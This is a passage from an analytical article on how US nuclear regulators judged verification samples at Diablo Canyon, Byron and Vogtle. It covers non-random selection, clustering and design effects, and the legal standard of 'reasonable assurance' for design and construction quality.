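One was that design errors differ too much in importance for a count to mean anything. The reviewers had opened about 300 files and closed many of them without finding an error. They put an error in class A if the design exceeded its limits and someone had to change the plant or its operating procedures. They put it in class B if the design appeared to exceed its limits but more realistic calculations or a new test could resolve the problem. The staff thought that class B errors had little or no safety significance in themselves and that the vast majority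 of class A errors at Diablo Canyon were relatively minor.

The staff also thought that an estimate of the remaining errors would be an extremely small part of what an engineer has to weigh. They thought it far more important to learn the character of the designers' judgements, and they trusted experts in plant design to choose work that would reveal it.

The four firms had never intended to use statistical sampling. Their original plans included an evaluation by an expert in statistics, but they later decided they didn't need one, partly because of the staff's view. When the complaints continued, they recommended a statistical review and accepted the statistician PG&E had retained. They conceded that the programme hadn't found every error, but thought it very unlikely that significant ones remained.

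PG&E offered a predicted error rate, which Stanley Kaplan, an engineer and applied mathematician, had calculated from the reviewers' findings using Bayesian methods. He warned the tribunal to take his results with "a large grain of salt". The opponents' experts rejected them outright because the reviewers had not selected their samples at random. A Bayesian calculation can use a non-random sample, but in addition to a prior, it then needs an assumption about how the selection relates to the errors.

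The staff's point about severity is a good reason not to add up all the errors, but it is a weak argument against random selection. If the concern is errors that force a change to the plant, the reviewers can define those in advance, examine a random sample and calculate a bound on that kind of error alone.

### The ruling

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board, a tribunal within the NRC, heard fifteen days of evidence and issued its decision, ALAB-763, on 20 March 1984. The Board dealt with the statistical objection to the seismic review in a footnote. PG&E's team had re-examined essentially the whole seismic design, so the choice of sample hardly mattered.

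The board accepted that nobody had selected the non-seismic work at random, but according to its decision in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) volume, the opponents had overlooked the legal standard. The NRC's quality assurance rules call for "adequate confidence" that a safety-related structure, system or component will perform satisfactorily in service. If the verification programme provided this, the board would have "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without endangering the public. The board called the standard qualitative and refused to translate it into an error rate. It added that a valid estimate of that rate would be of little use except in certain obvious situations, because nobody had ever determined an acceptable rate of design errors for a nuclear plant.

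The board also doubted that a random sampling programme as thorough as PG&E's review was practical. It cited testimony from Apostolakis and Samaniego that no one had ever developed one for a nuclear plant. Someone would first have to identify and group many thousands of design decisions. Those decisions are also interdependent, since each uses inputs from earlier decisions about the same system and the systems it interacts with. The board preferred a sample chosen with those connections in mind.

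The board then found for PG&E. It concluded that the errors were few and minor and showed no pervasive weakness in any area of design, and that the assurance was comparable to what a properly functioning quality assurance programme would have provided. But the board was puzzled that PG&E, having reviewed so much of the plant, had not finished the non-seismic review, which would have ended the speculation about the remainder.

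The board held that PG&E could have its design approved without statistical confidence. It never held that a judgement sample can produce such confidence, so the decision does not support attaching a figure such as 95% to a sample that experts have chosen.

### Confidence without a number

The board defined "adequate confidence" by comparison with a working quality assurance programme, not by a number. It acknowledged that such a programme can never guarantee an error-free design, but it cited no figure for how many errors one lets through. It therefore compared the unknown number of errors that PG&E's verification had missed with the unknown number that good quality assurance would have missed. In practice, "adequate confidence" meant that the verification work and the experts who defended it had persuaded the board. Cross-examination by determined opponents gives the board's judgment some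 weight. But that judgment doesn't show how bad the unexamined design could have been before the verification would probably have detected a problem, which is what an operating characteristic curve shows for a random sample.

At Diablo Canyon, nobody could separate the sample's contribution from that of the experts' general confidence in the designers. EPRI's "reasonable assurance" about parts for nuclear plants also draws on engineering knowledge, but anyone can calculate what its random sample contributes.

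The language also troubled Apostolakis because the NRC normally uses "reasonable assurance" to mean that a plant meeting its criteria is reasonably sure to be safe. PG&E was offering reasonable assurance that the plant met the criteria, and meeting them would itself give only reasonable assurance of safety. Apostolakis called this a novel notion whose implications weren't obvious.

He and the board agreed that nobody had set an acceptable error rate. He concluded that no one could call the remaining errors acceptable, while the board concluded that measuring them was largely pointless. The board's conclusion seems too strong. Even without an official threshold, a regulator would want to know whether the evidence was compatible with one wrong decision in ten or ruled out anything above one in a thousand.

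The programme's witnesses in effect accepted the first half of the dilemma. They agreed that errors probably remained, but thought it extremely unlikely that any were significant for safety. This conclusion relied heavily on the errors found so far having been minor, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. If, to invent a figure, the reviewers had found 20 errors, all minor, and these were a random sample of a much larger number in the design, then by the zero-error rule up to 14% of all the errors could still be serious, at 95% confidence. Even that bound didn't apply, because the errors they actually found weren't a random sample.

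Experts also judged each error to be minor. Apostolakis argued that the only practical way to test that judgement was a probabilistic risk assessment, which models how combinations of failures lead to an accident. In his experience, these assessments sometimes revealed paths to failure that knowledgeable designers had missed. He and three colleagues had found that components at one nuclear plant failed substantially more often than experts had predicted. The board replied that the opponents had offered no direct evidence that any particular error was serious.

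The board had a better case on practicality. A plant design doesn't come with a list of decisions to sample from. Picking whole systems at random wouldn't have helped much. If the plant had 20 comparable systems and a random three had no errors, the hypergeometric formula would support only the claim that at most 11 of the 20 contained an error. A random sample of individual decisions could be much larger, but a reviewer who checks each one in isolation may miss conflicts between them.

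Still, parts of a sampling frame already existed. For each category of the new seismic work, the reviewers obtained a complete index of the calculations and chose packages from it by judgement. They could have added a random selection from the same index with modest extra effort. For the non-seismic work, PG&E's witnesses had drawn up a chart of systems and engineering disciplines and divided it into "design elements", and Kaplan expressed his error rate per element. Turning such a chart into a usable frame would have taken substantial work, but PG&E had already spent more than two years on verification.

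### Following a fault through the plant

The horizontal slices worked differently from sampling. Once the reviewers understood a fault, PG&E's team could look for it everywhere, and a complete search requires no statistical inference.

In the seismic work, PG&E's team examined 88 supports for instrument tubing, chosen to represent the worst cases, and found two inadequate, both because of a particular cantilevered configuration. The team then looked for this configuration among all the tubing supports in the plant and found no other deficient ones. If the 88 had been a random sample from a long list, two failures would have supported a claim that at most 7% of the supports were inadequate. The search gave much stronger evidence about this one fault because it covered every support with that configuration, but it provided no information about supports that might fail for other reasons.

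A search of this kind is sound if the engineers have identified the cause correctly, can list every place where it might have operated, and can recognise the fault when they see it. Cantilevered supports meet these conditions well, because engineers can see the configuration and count the supports. Causes that lie in how people worked are harder to define, and Apostolakis found the programme's definitions unconvincing. He asked why one generic concern covered the choice of design pressures and temperatures but not other design parameters, such as stress and humidity, when published studies suggested that choosing parameters wrongly was a common source of error. The reviewers had also opened three files on misapplied computer programs but didn't treat them as a generic concern, because the programs and the types of error differed. Apostolakis thought "misapplication of computer programs" might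 reasonably count as one.

The more serious limitation is that engineers can follow up only the causes they have discovered. If a bad practice affected one in five of a long list of systems, three systems drawn at random would all be free of it 51% of the time. The practice would have to affect 63% of the systems for the chance of missing it to fall to 5%. The reviewers chose their three systems to cover many design groups and types of work, which probably made widespread practices easier to detect than this calculation suggests, though nobody can say by how much.

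The reviewers had other ways to discover a cause. They audited the quality assurance of nine contractors whose work had influenced the final design, including two whose work wasn't in the initial samples. One of these, Harding Lawson Associates, had analysed the soil and rock under the plant without a quality assurance programme, so the reviewers did extra checks on its results. They also benefited from the designers' use of the same methods throughout the plant. If every system relies on the same method for calculating the effects of a burst pipe, a reviewer who shows that the method is sound has learned something about every system. This inference relies on knowing how the engineers worked and doesn't require a random sample. Kempthorne and Samaniego were right that a judgement sample gives no measurable margin of error, but engineers can have other reasons for drawing conclusions about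 work they haven't examined.

Knowing about a shared method helps much less with isolated slips, such as an engineer picking up the wrong drawing. The five searches would have caught such a slip in the non-seismic design of a fourth system only if it resembled one of the known concerns. The remaining safeguard was PG&E's functional review, which covered part of every system the company had designed and found only a few errors, none significant for safety. The board treated this as partly confirming the independent reviewers' judgement. The review was the most direct evidence about the systems outside the sample, but it came from PG&E, whose design was in question, and its partner Bechtel, and the independent reviewers had not checked it.

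## Byron: rechecking the past approvals of quality inspectors

On 13 January 1984, two months before the Diablo Canyon ruling, another tribunal within the NRC refused an operating licence for the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois because nobody could show that the construction contractors' quality control inspectors had all been fit for the job. These inspectors had spent six years approving welds, pipes and cables. The plant's owner, Commonwealth Edison, had other inspectors repeat more than 200,000 of the old inspections. Edison could check past determinations directly because the contractors had records of who had inspected what, at least for most of the work, whereas the Diablo Canyon reviewers had no list of design decisions to sample from.

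### Doubts about the inspectors

The appeal decision, which Fitzgerald (1985) sent to the NRC's commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793*, recounts how the case began. Early in 1982 an NRC team found fault with how Byron's contractors judged prospective inspectors' abilities, set qualification criteria and documented certification. The team found no serious construction defects, but it had not looked at everything, and unqualified inspectors might have missed some.

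The contractors certified inspectors under stricter rules from September 1982, and Edison devised a reinspection programme for the work before that date. The licensing board had only a preliminary report on the programme when it refused the licence. It mainly doubted the inspectors of two contractors, the Hatfield Electric Company and the piping installer Hunter Corporation. Cassel (1984), a lawyer for the local groups that opposed the licence, recalled in a proposed ruling that the board had also seen no proof that the programme used a statistically significant and reliable sample. In May an appeal board agreed that the evidence so far didn't justify a licence, but told the licensing board to hear the final results.

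### How Edison chose what to recheck

Del George (1984), in *Summary of the Testimony of Louis O. Del George on Contention 1*, described the programme, whose development he had managed for Edison. The programme covered 8 of the 19 contractors that had done safety-related work, and those eight had done about 93% of that work. Of the other eleven, three were not subject to the certification standard, three were already undergoing extensive reinspection, and five had done work that nobody could now reach or re-create.

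At two contractors, Edison rechecked every inspector who had any reinspectable work. At the other six, it listed the inspectors by date of certification and selected the first and every fifth one after that. The NRC's senior resident inspector then added two to four inspectors per contractor, to include anyone whose certification the NRC might question. If an inspector had too little reinspectable work, generally fewer than 50 inspections, Edison replaced them with the next on the list. Edison rechecked 110 of the eight contractors' 356 inspectors, including 23 of Hatfield's 86 and 22 of Hunter's 84.

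The reinspectors repeated every inspection they could from each chosen inspector's first three months of work. Any disagreement with the original record counted against the inspector. If he had written down 3 feet 2 inches and the reinspector measured 11/16 of an inch less, the difference counted against him even if both lengths met the design. To pass, he needed 95% agreement on "objective" items, such as dimensions and material types, and 90% on "subjective" ones (welds judged by eye). If he fell short, the reinspectors moved on to his second three months. If he fell short again, they repeated all his work of that type, and Edison enlarged the sample of inspectors by up to half.

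Every inspector passed on the objective items. Five failed on welds from their first three months of work: one at Hatfield, one at Hunter and three at Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory (PTL), an independent testing firm. Four of them had done no later work, so Edison left their competence undecided and checked other inspectors in their place, who passed. The fifth, at PTL, also failed on his second three months. Edison then rechecked the rest of his accessible welds and added PTL's remaining weld inspectors to the recheck, all of whom passed.

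| Contractor and type of item | Reinspections | Disagreements | Valid discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatfield, objective | 60,245 | 2,115 | 432 |
| Hatfield, welds | 27,538 | 2,986 | 1,978 |
| Hunter, objective | 69,624 | 684 | 70 |
| Hunter, welds | 3,725 | 109 | 84 |
| PTL, objective | 6,016 | 66 | 65 |
| PTL, welds | 6,137 | 905 | 904 |

These are Del George's figures (the NRC staff's totals for Hatfield differ somewhat). A "valid" discrepancy is one that remained after comparison with the current design and installation limits, so it is closer to a false clearance than a mere disagreement is. Sargent & Lundy, which had designed the plant, evaluated the discrepancies, but only a sample of Hatfield's faulty welds. It concluded that none had "design significance", a lower threshold than safety significance.

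Del George concluded with "high confidence" that all the inspectors certified under the old practices had been adequately qualified, including those nobody had rechecked. He also concluded that Hatfield's and Hunter's work was adequate throughout the plant. Edison's report on the programme claimed, at 95% confidence, that Hunter's hardware inspections had a reliability (the percentage that were correct) of more than 99.9%.

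### What 22 inspectors can show about 84

Edison had complete rosters of inspectors, which gave it a sampling frame for a claim about their competence, but it didn't select inspectors at random. Because it always started with the first name, an inspector's place on the list determined whether he was in the sample. Picking the starting point at random from the first five names would have given every inspector a one-in-five chance of selection with no extra work.

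The fixed start probably did little harm. It would have misled people only if the bad inspectors had tended not to fall in every fifth place on a list ordered by date, and there is no obvious reason they would. In *Testimony of NRC Staff on Remanded Issues*, Little, Ward and colleagues conceded that the sampling was "not statistically conceived" but thought it large enough. Del George likewise relied on an engineering judgement that about 20% of a small group gives a reliable picture of the rest. He added that Military Standard 105D, a widely used set of sampling plans, would have required only 13 inspectors from a group the size of Hunter's.

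But a sample of this size could miss quite a few incompetent inspectors. If Edison had drawn 22 of Hunter's 84 inspectors at random and found them all competent, it could have used the hypergeometric formula to claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 9 of the 84 were incompetent. "High confidence" in all the inspectors requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the contractors trained them.

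The NRC staff's lawyer told a hearing that William Forney, an NRC official who had been the senior resident inspector at Byron, did not believe the programme's results showed how capable inspectors outside the sample were (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984). Forney accepted the staff's other conclusions, and according to the appeal decision he later called his differences with his colleagues tiny.

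### Brakes, steering and whip restraints

The opponents' statistician, Eugene Ericksen of Mathematica Policy Research, focused on the claims about the work. Unlike the statisticians at Diablo Canyon, he had enough data to calculate how much the lack of a random sample might matter.

In *Summary of the Testimony of Dr. Eugene P. Ericksen on Contention 1*, Ericksen (1984) objected first that Edison had lumped important and unimportant items together. He said it does little good to know that 99.5% of a car's parts passed a proper inspection if the other 0.5% are the brakes and the steering.

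His example from Byron was the inspection of components for piping and whip restraints, the steel structures that hold a pipe in place if it breaks. An Edison witness had put these inspections in his second most important safety category. The sampled inspectors had performed 4,321 of them, and the reinspectors repeated 4. Even if those 4 had been chosen at random and all were correct, the zero-error rule would allow an error rate of up to 53%. For the fitting and tack-welding of the same equipment, the reinspectors repeated 5 of 9,395 inspections.

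Hunter's figure of more than 99.9% covered these items too, but the evidence for it came from other items. Two types of inspection accounted for over 24,000 of Hunter's roughly 32,000 hardware reinspections in the list that Edison gave the opponents. Ericksen couldn't look for similar gaps at Hatfield because Edison had not broken down Hatfield's results in the same detail.

He proposed dividing the work into strata by type of task, difficulty of inspection and importance to safety, with a separate requirement for each. He suggested that a reasonable programme might have used the levels below. The last column shows the zero-error rule applied to each level, assuming random selection from a long list.

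| Type of item | Required reliability | Confidence | Checks needed, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical to safety | 100% | 100% | every item |
| Very important | 99.9% | 99% | 4,603 |
| Somewhat important | 99% | 95% | 299 |
| Least important | 90% | 95% | 29 |

Very important items require about 160 times as much checking as the least important ones. Engineers would have to decide which items justify the extra work, and Ericksen wanted them to state their reasons before the checking began. If they had classed the 4,321 piping and whip-restraint inspections as very important, the reinspectors would have had to repeat 2,600 of them and find no errors.

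After the reinspections, Edison had engineers evaluate how serious the discrepancies were. For that reason, Del George denied that a 95% pass mark meant that 5% of the work could be defective. But the engineers could evaluate only the discrepancies that the reinspectors had found. Hatfield's inspectors had made an estimated 312,000 weld inspections, and the reinspectors repeated fewer than 28,000 of them. If valid discrepancies were as common in the rest, at about 7%, nobody had evaluated about 20,000 more.

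Most of the unexamined discrepancies would probably have been harmless. Del George explained that a disproportionate share of Hatfield's discrepancies involved welds in thin sheet steel, which carry low loads and which the inspectors had judged by a code for structural steel. In tests on similar rejected welds from another project, the sheet metal nearly always failed before the weld. This is good evidence about sheet-steel welds, but weaker evidence about whether a few of the unexamined discrepancies were of a rarer, more serious kind.

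### Work that nobody could recheck

Ericksen next objected that Edison had drawn conclusions about work that had no chance of selection. The types of work he listed in an attachment included, for Hatfield, conduit embedded in concrete, underground ducts and every weld whose original inspector nobody could identify. For Hunter they included pressure tests of piping and the coverings of buried pipe, and for PTL the placing of concrete. Some work, such as Hatfield's cable pan covers, could have been reinspected but was still left out because no sampled inspector had checked any in his first three months. Work an inspector did after those three months was generally outside the sample too.

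Del George replied that the programme tested certification practices, which were the same for accessible and inaccessible work. The pipe and conduit inside the concrete were also the same kind as those in the open, and the same people had often inspected both. According to Ericksen, Edison's witness Anand Singh, who presented the reliability estimates, seemed to say under cross-examination that such inferences were possible because the inspectors were homogeneous.

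These reasons to expect similar error rates in visible and hidden work may well be right, but they are assumptions about the hidden work, and Edison had no sample of it to test them against. The 95% figure for the visible work therefore doesn't apply to the hidden work.

Del George's own testimony describes a case in which work classed as inaccessible was later inspected. In a separate reinspection of more than 4,000 cable tray hangers, Hatfield classed the connections of 345 as inaccessible because of fireproofing or walls, and relied on their weld records instead. In 1984 an NRC inspector asked for these hangers to be reinspected with the fireproofing off. The reinspection found 129 apparent discrepancies. Of these, 91 were gaps that inspectors had not been required to look for until that February, and most of the others met current design requirements. Eleven discrepancies were valid,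 each on a different hanger, so about 3% of the 345 hangers had a valid discrepancy that the records had not shown.

### Why 1,476 checks were worth 282

Edison took its reliability formula, a version of the zero-error rule, from an engineering textbook. The programme had found thousands of discrepancies, so a rule for samples without errors makes sense only if "error" means a discrepancy with design significance.

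The formula also assumes a simple random sample of inspections. Edison had instead chosen inspectors and included all the reinspectable work from each one's early months, which statisticians call clustering.

Ericksen illustrated the effect with two inspectors who each measure a three-inch pipe twice. Mr Short gets 2 inches both times and Mr Long gets 4. If two of the four measurements are picked at random, four of the six possible pairs average 3 inches, but if the sample is both measurements from one inspector, the average is always an inch off.

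The effect of clustering depends on the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which measures how alike two determinations by the same inspector tend to be. A second check on the same inspector is as informative as a check on a different inspector when ρ = 0, but adds nothing when ρ = 1, because each inspector is then either always right or always wrong.

To see the effect on a sample, score each check 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let σ² be the variance of a single score. The average of *m* independent scores has variance σ²/*m*. If the *m* scores come from one inspector, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ² to the variance of their sum:

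variance of the sum = *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of checks by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent checks that would be equally informative.

Suppose reviewers repeat 50 inspections by each of 20 inspectors, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, so the 1,000 checks provide roughly as much information as 290 independent checks. If the reviewers find no errors, the approximate upper bound on the error rate is 3/290, or 1.0%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent checks would give.

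Ericksen made this calculation for Hunter's documentation of component inspections for piping and whip restraints. The reinspectors had repeated 1,476 of 37,230 inspections, all originally done by six inspectors, an average of 246 each. He estimated ρ for Hunter's inspectors at about 0.017. Even a ρ this small gives a design effect of 5.2 (1 + 245 × 0.017) and reduces the effective sample to 282. Military Standard 105D, which Singh had used to judge the samples, required 500.

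More checks on the same six inspectors would not have raised the effective sample size to 500, because it can't exceed the number of inspectors divided by ρ (about 348 here). At 246 checks each, reaching 500 would have taken eleven inspectors.

The same ceiling undermines the figure of more than 99.9% for Hunter's hardware. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent checks without an error. Edison rechecked 22 Hunter inspectors, and at Ericksen's value of ρ, their work could provide the equivalent of at most 1,276 independent checks.

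Ericksen also said that Edison's samples were too small to assure even 99% reliability at 95% confidence. That is correct for the documentation inspections, where the sample of 282 falls just short of the 299 required. It seems too harsh for Hunter's work as a whole, where the 73,349 reinspections were equivalent to about 1,250 independent ones. That would put the bound near 0.24% if the selection had been random and the work formed a single population.

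These corrections are rough. They treat the inspectors as having equal numbers of checks, and Ericksen estimated ρ from discrepancies in general. Serious errors may cluster more or less than trivial ones, and we can't tell which from the programme's data because it found no serious errors. An average correlation can also hide a single very bad inspector. Sixteen Hunter inspectors had done the documentation inspections. If one of them had approved everything without looking, a random sample of six inspectors would have missed him 62.5% of the time.

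The inspectors almost certainly differed in their error rates. Ericksen ran F tests, which compare the variation between inspectors with what chance alone would produce, and rejected equal error rates at all three contractors at the 1% level. The weld results at PTL also suggest a difference. Reinspectors disagreed with 14.7% of the original weld inspections there, but an inspector could pass only with a disagreement rate of 10% or less, so the few who failed must have raised the overall rate above 10%.

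Ericksen treated these differences as violating the formula's assumption that every inspection has the same chance of being correct. They would not have mattered if Edison had drawn individual inspections at random, but it sampled by inspector.

That was a sensible way to draw the sample for testing inspectors. Edison wanted to know whether each inspector could do the job, and a few scattered checks of everyone's work would not have shown that. The mistake was to reuse the results as if they came from a random sample of the work.

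### Were the first three months the worst?

Edison and the NRC staff argued that the sample, if anything, made the work look worse than it was. They said that an inspector who lacks training or experience will make most of his mistakes when he starts, and the sample covered each inspector's first three months. If they are right, the error rate in the sample is an upper limit for later work, so leaving out the later months does not weaken the conclusion.

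Dev Kochhar, another witness for the opponents, argued the opposite. He said inspection is repetitive and dull, so a newly trained inspector grows bored and careless over time. The licensing board thought his short-term studies gave too little support for this. It also called the point irrelevant, because it wanted to know whether the inspectors had been properly trained and qualified when they began.

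Both effects are plausible, and the programme collected almost no data that could distinguish them. Reinspectors generally looked at later work only when an inspector had failed on his early work or had done too little of it. A random sample of the same inspectors' later work would have tested the assumption. Without that sample, the early-work argument supports the claim about initial competence much better than the claim about six years of construction.

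### The ruling

The licensing board reversed its refusal in a supplemental decision, LBP-84-41, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission printed among its rulings for October 1984. According to the appeal decision that Fitzgerald circulated, the board approved the three-month period, the pass marks and the way Edison had selected inspectors. It found reasonable assurance that all the inspectors in question at Hatfield, Hunter and PTL had been competent. It considered the absence of any discrepancy with design significance a "strong indication" that the inspectors had not overlooked significant safety defects.

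The board was more careful about the quality of the work itself, saying that the data were a by-product of a test of inspectors and had limited value as a measure of quality. It was still impressed that so many reinspections, over such a broad range of work, had revealed nothing significant, and it found the work adequate on the evidence from the whole proceeding. Edison had not asked the board to rely on the reliability figures. Its witnesses said that they based their conclusion on engineering judgement, independent of the statistics.

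The opponents appealed, arguing that the programme had to show that the inspectors had not missed dangerous defects, and that it had rechecked too little of the most important work to show this. The appeal board rejected this argument on 20 December 1984. It said that the case had begun with missing proof of the inspectors' qualifications, and that no one had discovered a dangerous defect that the inspectors had missed. If the programme established that the inspectors were competent, the board could presume that they had found any defects that mattered.

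This reasoning shifts the claim from the determinations to the inspectors who made them. It is a reasonable way to decide whether to trust an inspection system and avoids the need for a random sample of welds. But the presumption is only as strong as the test of competence, and an inspector could pass that test even if reinspectors disagreed with one in ten of their weld determinations. The ruling doesn't establish an error rate for the work or support the 99.9% figure.

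The appeal board also did not decide whether Ericksen's statistics were right. The licensing board had excluded part of his testimony, partly because it considered him unqualified to appraise the programme. On appeal, the opponents' lawyer conceded that the excluded criticism had no bearing on whether the programme could establish the inspectors' competence, so the appeal board called it irrelevant. It upheld the decision to license the plant.

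## Vogtle: a regulator checks the decisions it thinks matter most

The NRC licensed Diablo Canyon and Byron in two steps, first to build and then to operate, so the arguments about quality came when the plants were nearly finished. Newer rules, known as Part 52, allow one combined licence for both. The licence lists in advance what the builder must prove before starting the reactor. Each entry has a design commitment, a method of checking it and a criterion for passing. The NRC calls these entries *inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria*, or ITAAC. Vogtle, in Waynesboro, Georgia, was the first plant to complete the process. The licensee, Southern Nuclear, built two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors there, Units 3 and 4.

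For each ITAAC, Southern Nuclear had to determine that the criterion was met and send the NRC a closure notice explaining why. The NRC then had to find that all the criteria were met before anyone could load fuel. The licence therefore provided a complete list of determinations, which the Diablo Canyon reviewers had lacked. Unit 3 had 398 ITAAC, according to *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) Finding Marks a Critical Step Leading Up*, from Southern Company, the licensee's parent. Southern Nuclear reported the last of them complete on 29 July 2022, and five days later the NRC made its finding, the first of its kind.

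### How the NRC chose what to inspect

NRC staff read every closure notice, but they planned to inspect the work itself for only some ITAAC, which they called *targeted*. *Construction Inspection Program* (2006), the NRC's manual chapter for these inspections, explains why the staff decided against acceptance sampling. They wanted to make the most of limited inspection time, and with a ranking they could send inspectors to the work most worth inspecting and revise the order as they learned how the licensee was performing. Random sampling is more flexible than this suggests, since the NRC could have given important ITAAC a higher chance of selection and revised those chances between draws.

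The staff first sorted the ITAAC into families, using a grid with 19 rows and six columns. The rows are mostly parts of the plant, such as piping, valves and electrical cable, and the columns are kinds of checking, such as welding and operational testing. Some of the 114 cells are empty, and each of the others holds one family. The staff reasoned that seeing the licensee do one job properly gives some evidence about other jobs of the same kind.

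Panels of NRC staff then ranked the ITAAC. The NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the method in *Staff Approach to Verifying the Closure of Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance* (2007). The panels considered five attributes:

- safety significance
- how prone the work was to error
- how much experience the builders had with it
- whether there was another way to verify it
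- how much attention the licensee was giving it

To weight the attributes, the staff used the *analytic hierarchy process*, in which experts compare two attributes at a time. Suppose they judge safety significance twice as important as proneness to error, and proneness to error twice as important as inexperience. The weights are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Real answers are rarely this consistent. The experts might also judge safety significance three times as important as inexperience, although their other two answers imply four times. The method then calculates compromise weights from all the comparisons.

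Three NRC staff members described the next step in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The score for an ITAAC is, in outline,

*R* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

where each *w* is the weight of an attribute and each *u* is the panel's rating of the ITAAC on that attribute. With the invented weights and ratings from 0 to 1, an ITAAC rated 0.9 for safety, 0.5 for proneness to error and 0.2 for inexperience scores 0.69. One rated 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.34.

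In the version that the Advisory Committee reviewed, the panels also rated how much it would matter if nobody inspected the ITAAC. The staff scored each ITAAC using the weighted differences between the two sets of ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They targeted every ITAAC that scored above 0.4, plus at least one from any family that had none above it. This selected about 35% to 45% of the ITAAC for the AP1000 and for another design, the advanced boiling water reactor. We can't apply those percentages directly to Unit 3's 398 ITAAC, because Southern Nuclear later merged some ITAAC and the NRC dropped some of its targets.

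The staff had set 0.4 as a cut-off on a priority scale by engineering judgement, and it implied nothing about error rates. The Commission nevertheless referred to "statistical thresholds" when it asked whether the committee could review the method (Vietti-Cook (2007), in *Staff Requirements*). The staff also tried lower cut-offs and concluded that the extra ITAAC would not improve the sample. Because construction had not started, this test could show only that the extra ITAAC seemed less worth inspecting, not whether the licensee would complete them correctly.

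### What a closure notice can reveal

Staff reviewed every notice, so every determination at Vogtle received some kind of second look. The NRC's final 98-page *ITAAC Review Status Report* (2022) for Unit 3 links the notices to the staff's checklists and any related inspection reports. But someone reading a notice can mainly judge whether the licensee used an acceptable method and reported a passing result, and can't tell from the notice whether a gauge was misread.

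A reader of the notices could miss even a disagreement about the method. *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024) describes an ITAAC on controlling the access of people and vehicles. Southern Nuclear thought it only had to inspect how the barriers were arranged, while the NRC also wanted proof that they worked. Southern Nuclear eventually did the tests. The report concluded that more detail in the notices would have revealed the disagreement much earlier.

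The document review therefore covered every ITAAC, but reviewers had a limited ability to recognise a false clearance. Inspectors were better able to recognise one by checking the work directly, but they did this for only some ITAAC, and often checked only part of the work behind each, such as a few of its welds or valve tests.

### What inspectors caught at Unit 3

The best-known faults at Unit 3 concerned electrical cables. A nuclear plant has duplicate safety equipment, and its builders run the cables through separate conduits and trays, called raceways, so that a single event such as a fire can't disable both sets. An NRC list of findings records that on 13 May 2021 inspectors identified raceways and connections that the licensee had not installed according to its drawings and procedures. On 21 June, S&P Global (2021) reported that the NRC was starting a special inspection after the plant's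 owners reported significant errors in installing cables. Workers had already spent thousands of hours correcting them.

The special inspection found that Southern Nuclear had not adequately separated safety cables from other cables for the reactor coolant pumps and for equipment that shuts the reactor down safely, ENR reported in *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays*. The second violation, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was that the company had failed to promptly identify and correct continuing separation problems and widespread deficiencies in seismic supports. In November the NRC finalised two findings and increased its oversight of Unit 3.

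It is hard to credit or blame targeting for this. The owners reported errors themselves, and the NRC launched the special inspection in response to a known problem. The faults also seem to have been common, so almost any selection would have included some.

By then the NRC was also allowing inspectors to *bundle* similar ITAAC. Under the NRC's *Construction Inspection Program* (2020), staff could sign off a targeted ITAAC without inspecting any of its work directly, if they had inspected others in the bundle and the licensee's procedures. The NRC named cable separation as a good candidate for bundling. Bundling makes sense for catching a mistake that many crews are making but, as at Diablo Canyon, it offers much less protection against an isolated one, such as a single misrouted cable in a room that nobody visits.

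The NRC (2021) saw no immediate safety concern, because the reactor held no fuel and Southern Nuclear had to resolve the cable problems before the final finding. A construction fault becomes a false clearance only if someone approves the work while the fault remains. The 2021 findings therefore show that there were construction faults, but not how often the closure notices were wrong.

Some of the faults inspectors caught barely mattered. One ITAAC required coatings inside the containment building to have a dry film density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. The NRC found a batch at 99.88, and someone had to analyse whether it was acceptable. The NRC created a category of minor findings for such cases.

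What the inspectors missed is unknown, and the selection method could not provide an estimate because it included no random check of the ITAAC below the threshold.

### "Reasonable assurance" again

In the 2006 chapter, the NRC said the ranking was meant to give reasonable assurance that no significant flaw by the licensee would go undetected, and treated this as equivalent to all the ITAAC being satisfied. But the coating batch failed a criterion without being a significant flaw, so the two are not equivalent. In 2007, the Commission focused on the licensee's procedures. It wanted inspections to provide confidence that Southern Nuclear and other licensees had effective ways of completing and verifying ITAAC, and so reasonable assurance that their notices were accurate. The licensing board at Byron had reasoned similarly when it inferred the quality of inspectors' work from their competence.

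The NRC did not attach a confidence level to the result. Its staff presented the ranking as "smart" sampling, not statistical sampling aimed at a specified confidence level. After both units were finished, Nist and Lopez-Santiago again wrote of "reasonable assurance", which they based on the review of all the notices combined with inspections of selected ITAAC and of the licensee's programmes.

A random sample would not have proved the legal finding either, because that finding covers every criterion. If only one criterion were unmet, the sample would have had to include 379 of Unit 3's 398 ITAAC to have a 95% chance of catching it.

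Inspecting a random 40% of the ITAAC, or 159 of the 398, could have supported a weaker claim. If inspectors had found all 159 criteria met, the hypergeometric formula would have given 95% confidence that at most 5 of the 398 were unmet, assuming that an inspection always recognises an unmet criterion. The NRC could therefore have calculated a confidence bound from a similar amount of inspection, but it would have spent much of that effort on ITAAC it considered unimportant.

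### Finding faults and estimating their rate

The argument for targeting is that inspectors find more serious faults per hour when they look in the right places. Suppose, in an invented example, that 20 of 400 determinations are false clearances, and 14 of those are among the 160 determinations that experts rank highest. Inspecting those 160 would find 14 false clearances and leave 6, while inspecting 160 at random would find 8 on average and leave 12. The experts' selection is clearly better for fixing faults before anyone loads fuel, and more so if the 14 are also the most dangerous.

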